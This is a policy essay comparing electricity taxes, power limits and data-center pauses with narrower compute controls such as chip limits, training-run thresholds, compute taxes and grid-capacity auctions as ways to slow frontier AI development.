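Even 1 percent is too high, because it includes power that operators save without computing less. If we count only the computing they give up, the best general tax is about half a percent of the harm.

With straight-line demand curves, AI's share of the response is also the share of the ideal tax's benefit that the single tax achieves.

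| What the government taxes | AI's share of the response |
|---|---|
| All electricity in the United States | about 1% |
| All electricity where data centers use a quarter of it | at most 15% |
| Electricity used by American data centers | about 40% |
| AI's electricity only | 100% |

The 40 percent figure assumes that AI and other computing respond equally to price. Most of the gain in selectivity comes from narrowing the tax to data centers, though a data center tax is still less selective than the gasoline tax.

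Fullerton and colleagues found that a tax on output shouldn't be set lower just because it is imprecise. If an emissions tax would raise the product's price by 12 percent, the output tax should be 12 percent too. But in their model the whole industry pollutes, whereas most of the people paying an electricity tax do no harm of this kind, which is why the best electricity tax is so low.

Diamond's formula assumes that each user's demand depends only on price. *Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing* (Struyven, 2012) shows that the formula can fail when users compete for space. In its example, one driver cares mainly about the toll and another mainly about congestion. A toll drives the first off the road and the second takes the space, so the best toll is zero even though both drivers cause harm. Similarly, on a crowded grid, a power tax could make factories cut back and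 leave their capacity to AI developers who barely notice the tax.

### Four tests for a control

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the main case for controlling AI through compute. They judge each input to AI by whether a government can detect it, measure it and deny people access to it, and by how few suppliers it has. They rate compute high on all four tests, and data, algorithms and skilled people only low or medium. Access to compute is easier to deny because two people can't use the same chip's capacity at the same time, while a published algorithm can be copied almost for free.

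The table applies these tests to electricity and to four narrower controls.

| Control | Can a government see it? | Can it deny it? | Can it measure it? | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General limit on electricity | Yes, but not what it is used for | On the grid, but not easily on site | Very accurately | Many power plants and utilities |
| Advanced chips | At the factory; less easily after sale | Yes, before sale | Yes, by number and speed | A handful |
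| Large training runs | Mostly through developers' reports | Yes, if it can detect them | Roughly | Tens of developers |
| Tax on compute | Through owners' records | No, only make it dearer | Yes, with an agreed unit | A few large owners |
| Special tariff for large computing sites | The site, but not its work | On the grid | Power yes, AI's share no | Hundreds of utilities |

Electricity is easy to measure, but it has many suppliers, which makes it harder to control. Advanced chips are the best target overall. Sastry and colleagues point out that one company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only one other company, ASML, can supply.

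### Chips and training runs

American chip controls apply to exports, so they affect where AI computing happens more than how much of it American companies can do. A domestic limit on buying AI chips would be much more selective than a limit on power, because few other industries buy these chips. It would still affect some scientific computing, and it would not restrict the use of chips already installed.

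Governments have adopted reporting rules for large training runs, but not limits on them. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to notify regulators of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. A 2025 California law sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and makes developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

Thresholds on training compute can cover training that a limit on a site's power would miss. A site just under New York's 50 MW threshold could hold about 31,000 GPUs. If each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a plausible rate for an older AI chip, the site would reach a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations in about three months. Newer chips would take less time.

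A cap on the size of training runs would be precise, but it would become less effective as better algorithms let developers train stronger models below the same threshold. It also wouldn't restrict experiments. Sastry and colleagues warn that a trained model needs little compute to run, so copies are hard to trace once they spread.

Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal that Gan analyzes, would combine several of these controls. The United States and China would declare their compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centers, and developers could train models only in audited clusters. The plan would pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040.

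Monitoring on that scale may be hard to sustain. In Gan's illustrative example, both countries gain enough to cover its cost for about 19 months, after which a secret breakout becomes too hard to deter. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, still well short of five years. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start.

### Taxes on computing

In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Albrecht explains that "compute tax" can mean a tax on the stock of chips and data centers or a tax on the flow of answers and images they produce. Albrecht regards a ban on data centers as an extreme tax on the stock.

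A House bill introduced in August 2026 would tax large AI companies. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, they would pay 2 percent of the value of their tokens (the small units of data that models process) or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever was more. The rates would rise with unemployment. If companies passed on a 3 percent tax in full and the price elasticity of demand (ε) were 1, customers would buy about 3 percent less computing. Electricity prices would have to rise by more than 40 percent to have the same effect, and every other electricity user would have to pay the increase too.

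A tax on AI sales is poorly aimed at frontier research, because experiments don't generate sales. It would slow research mainly by leaving developers less money to spend. A tax on the stock of chips, or on each hour that a chip runs, would apply to chips used for research as well as those used to serve customers.

Other American proposals use energy or buildings as the tax base. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI companies partly on the energy their data centers use. Senator Ron Wyden has proposed a new excise tax and a cut in data centers' tax benefits. Senator Mark Warner would stop companies from immediately deducting the full cost of an AI data center unless it met a high environmental standard. The Tax Foundation, a think tank, notes that Warner's definition covers any site that uses at least 20 percent of its capacity for AI. That threshold is higher than British Columbia's 10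 percent, but it would still cover sites that mostly do other work.

Gordon and Patel argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* that a tax can't both slow AI much and raise a lot of money, because a tax that sharply reduces AI use leaves less to tax. They add that a compute tax would raise less as training became more efficient. The lost revenue is a serious problem for someone who wants to fund help for displaced workers, but less of one for someone who wants to slow AI. Someone who wants to slow AI would worry instead that efficiency gains would let developers improve it without paying the tax.

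The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo thinks a compute tax is too blunt, PYMNTS reported, because it would also slow drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection. It could also push AI development overseas. Sastry and colleagues would reduce the harm to these other uses by exempting small-scale and non-AI computing. A general power tax would be even less selective, since it would affect the same computers along with every home and factory.

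Brookings' *Future tax policy* likens a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution, and ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) says governments should help workers adapt instead of slowing AI. Both arguments are objections to slowing AI at all, so they don't help someone choose between a compute tax and a limit on power. The steel comparison does fit electricity better than compute, because so many industries need electricity.

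Faivre and Cen (2026) survey the options in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* and conclude that governments should match each tax to a specific harm. An electricity tax is a good match for pollution or strain on the grid, but the danger from a new model doesn't depend on how much electricity its training used.

### Special electricity rates

Hydro-Québec already charges a different rate for some kinds of computing, and many American utilities could do the same. *How Will Data Centers Pay for Power?*, in American Affairs, reports that data center companies resisted separate treatment for years. It argues that regulators should treat them as "a parallel industry" with its own rules.

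The essay mainly proposes auctioning grid capacity every one to three years. A utility would offer the capacity it could build, data centers would make binding bids, and the utility would choose the combination of bids worth the most per megawatt. Any money above the cost of the new equipment would reduce other customers' bills. Winners could resell their rights but would lose them if they didn't use them.

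Such an auction would protect other customers without slowing AI. It rewards developers who can pay the most and build the fastest, and the essay presents it as a way to make more computing possible. A government that wanted less computing could use the same auction but offer less capacity, as British Columbia does.

### Power as a supplement

The best argument for using electricity to control AI is that it could support narrower rules. A gigawatt campus is hard to hide, and Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers of 100 MW or more existed in 2023. These sites usually need permission to connect to the grid, and inspectors often have to approve a building's wiring before the utility turns on the power.

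A government could attach duties to that permission, such as requiring the operator to disclose who owns the site, who its main customers are and whether they will train frontier models there. The European Union already requires operators of data centers above 500 kW to report energy use every year, but not what the computers are used for.

An operator that agrees to be cut off during shortages has to decide what to switch off first. It must sort its work into jobs that can wait, such as most training, and jobs that can't, such as software that a hospital relies on. The government could also use this information to learn, before an emergency, which sites it can shut down without endangering anyone.

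Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxide pollution may offer a way to separate AI from other computing. Fullerton and colleagues describe how large heat and power producers without measuring equipment pay for an assumed level of emissions, which is higher than most plants emit, so they have a reason to install the equipment. A utility could charge every large data center as if it ran only AI, then give refunds to operators whose audited records showed otherwise. Operators would have to prove what they run, and the government would no longer have to guess from meter readings.

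Power records would also provide a second check on other controls. If a chip registry missed 20 percent of large sites and grid records missed 30 percent, and the gaps were unrelated, the two together would miss only 6 percent. In practice they would miss more, because a developer hiding its chips would also have a reason to avoid the grid. But if power records made monitoring cheaper, an agreement like Plan A could last longer.

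On-site generation is the biggest weakness, because a developer with its own power plant doesn't need a utility's permission. Governments could, however, put the same conditions in air permits. Developers could also split their work among small sites, or change what they run after the utility connects them. Utilities have no expertise in judging AI models, so another agency would have to check what operators report. Disclosure doesn't slow AI unless a government acts on what it learns.

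### Is a blunt rule that passes better than a precise one that doesn't?

Supporters of data center pauses could accept all of this and still prefer a pause, because many governments have already adopted one, while the AI taxes in Congress are still proposals. People can see a data center and understand a ban on building it, but few could explain a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. If a precise rule would slow AI four times as much as a pause but were a tenth as likely to pass, pursuing the pause would slow AI more on average.

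This argument is much stronger for pauses than for general limits on power, which would raise the electricity bills that voters already object to. A general limit is therefore less popular than a pause, and it is also less precise than a control on compute.

The main reply is that a badly aimed rule could discredit better ones. If people come to associate AI safety with disputed claims about water use, or with one political party, later proposals to regulate training may face more opposition. If a pause delayed almost nothing, legislators might also conclude that limits don't work. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, says the risks of poorly executed restraint include backlash and polarization without any gain in safety. He still wants governments to be able to slow AI if safety requires it, and sees the narrow supply chain for compute as an important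 source of leverage.

There is little evidence yet that data center limits have become partisan. In Texas, a Republican governor ordered a pause and the Democrat who won the election promised another pause. It is also not clear that precise tools are unpopular. The Cato Institute (2026), which criticizes new AI taxes, describes a growing cross-party consensus in favor of them. It quotes the economist Simon Johnson calling a compute tax "a sensible policy lever" for slowing automation.

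But neither group of supporters mainly wants to slow frontier AI. Many voters who oppose data centers would be satisfied if the companies paid the full cost of their power, and most backers of AI taxes want money for workers. A government could give both groups what they want without slowing AI development much.
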